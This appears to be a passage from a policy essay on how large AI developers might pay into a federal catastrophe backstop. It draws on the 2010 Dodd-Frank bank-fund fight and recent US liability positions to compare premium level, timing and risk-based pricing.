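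Public hostility also limits what developers can ask for openly, because few members of Congress would want to defend a visible subsidy for companies worth a trillion dollars. In a post quoted in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026), Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed making AI companies liable for what their bots do instead of rewarding them with an exemption. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus to expect more scrutiny of the environmental and social effects of building data centers, according to *Anthropic Filing Reveals Concerns Over Data Center Pushback* (Raimonde, 2026).

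Rivalry and low stakes also matter. A developer has limited political influence and may prefer to use it on liability law, data centers or the rules for releasing models. Halving a $200 million premium would save it only about 0.3% of revenue. A charge this small is easier to impose, but it is also easier for a developer to ignore when deciding how careful to be.

### The bank fund that Congress dropped

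The closest precedent is the fight in 2010 over who would pay when a large American financial company failed. The House had passed a bill in December 2009 to collect up to $150 billion from large financial companies in advance. A Senate committee's version called for $50 billion. Sheila Bair, who chaired the FDIC, favored collecting the money in advance, partly because a company that later failed would already have contributed.

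Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, attacked the $50 billion as a bailout fund that would encourage more rescues. The Obama administration preferred to collect the money after a failure. In May 2010 the Senate voted 93 to 5 for an amendment that removed the fund. The following month, negotiators added a levy of about $19 billion on large banks and hedge funds to pay for the bill, then took it out to keep a few Republican votes.

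Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the FDIC can instead borrow from the Treasury to wind up a failed company. It normally has five years to repay the loan, using the company's assets first. If those aren't enough, it must charge other large financial companies.

The outcome suited the many large financial companies that had opposed paying in advance, but their influence doesn't fully explain it. The most effective public argument against the advance charge was hostile to banks, and McConnell's side won by presenting the charge as a favor to them. An AI fund could be attacked in the same way.

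The companies had much less success in avoiding risk-based pricing. Congress gave up the advance payment, but the law requires any charge after a failure to rise with a company's size and risk. Regulators haven't yet had to impose such a charge, so nobody knows how much it would vary between companies.

The result wasn't inevitable, either. By the end of 2023, eurozone banks had paid about €78 billion into a similar fund, before anyone needed the money. Each bank's contribution depended on its size and a risk multiplier between 0.8 and 1.5. Europe's large banks could not prevent an advance charge, but the riskiest bank paid less than twice as much as the safest bank of the same size.

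### Washington's changing position

The first public fight over an AI "backstop" was about financing. On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested at a conference that the government might guarantee some of the borrowing for AI chips and data centers. After an outcry, she said OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop. Sacks, then still at the White House, ruled out a federal bailout and said the country had at least five major developers, so others would replace any that failed.

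His argument is a good answer to a company that claims to be indispensable. It works less well when a disaster hits all five companies at once, for example because customers stop trusting AI agents altogether.

Sam Altman had told an interviewer that the government would end up as the insurer of last resort for AI. During the same dispute, he explained that he meant in a catastrophe, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and said he did not think the government should write insurance policies for AI companies. A developer that expects government help after a catastrophe, even without insurance, has little reason to pay for a policy.

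The administration's position on liability has changed. In March 2026 it recommended that states not hold developers liable when other people use their models unlawfully (Tran, 2026, *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*). By September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was saying that the government would not become a "liability shield" for AI companies, and that the companies could "slow down any time they want to" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He accused them of warning about extinction while asking the government to take the liability. However, the request on record that month was for an exemption from antitrust law, which would not have protected anyone from an accident claim.

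In October, Trump's new AI task force warned developers that they had to report security incidents and fix the harm or face consequences. On November 12 it recommended that agencies limit regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months, because officials feared that the threat of punishment was discouraging companies from sharing information about cyber incidents (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*).

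The November advice is the best evidence so far that developers' knowledge gives them leverage, because the government offered them leniency in return for information it lacked. The advice may also be sensible policy; American aviation regulators have long waived some penalties for pilots who report their own mistakes. A year earlier, ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) described immunity from liability as a possible "carrot" for companies that accept outside audits and disclose more. The recommendation covers only agency penalties, so victims could still sue, and it includes no federal money.

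### Level, timing or differences

The table shows what the five developers in the earlier example would gain each year from three changes in the terms. Each developer owes a flat $200 million a year, and one is half as risky as each of the others.

| Change | Safest developer | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Congress halves the total | Saves $100 million | Saves $100 million |
| Congress collects nothing until a disaster | Saves $200 million until then | Saves $200 million until then |
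| Congress charges by risk instead | Saves $89 million | Pays $22 million more |

Developers' leverage would probably most affect when they pay. All five gain from paying later, and they can argue for this without asking for a subsidy, since they would still be promising to pay. If the total risk is 1% a year, there is about a 90% chance that none of them would pay anything in the first ten years. Public anger at the companies could even help them if opponents called an advance fund a bailout, as happened in 2010.

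Paying after a disaster would also increase the developers' leverage. If a disaster left the government with $79.5 billion to recover and bankrupted the developer responsible, the other four would owe nearly $20 billion each. Spread over five years, that is about $4 billion a year, or 12% of Anthropic's recent revenue. These four could then argue, much more credibly than they can now, that collecting the money would endanger the stock market and the country's lead over China.

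Large AI developers would have less influence over the level of an advance premium. They all want it lower, but a premium of a few hundred million dollars would not threaten companies of this size, and any large discount would be easy to criticize. A cap on liability would be worth more to them and harder for voters to notice, as it is for nuclear operators.

Developers would have the least leverage over how premiums differ between them, because they would be bargaining against one another. If they couldn't agree, Congress might still choose a flat rate because it is simple, and if it chose a risk-based rate, the companies' expertise could still shape the formula. But even if the government agreed to let developers pay after a disaster, it could require by law that riskier companies pay more, as Congress did in 2010. It could also require each developer to set aside collateral in proportion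 to its risk, so that some of the money would be available when a disaster happened.
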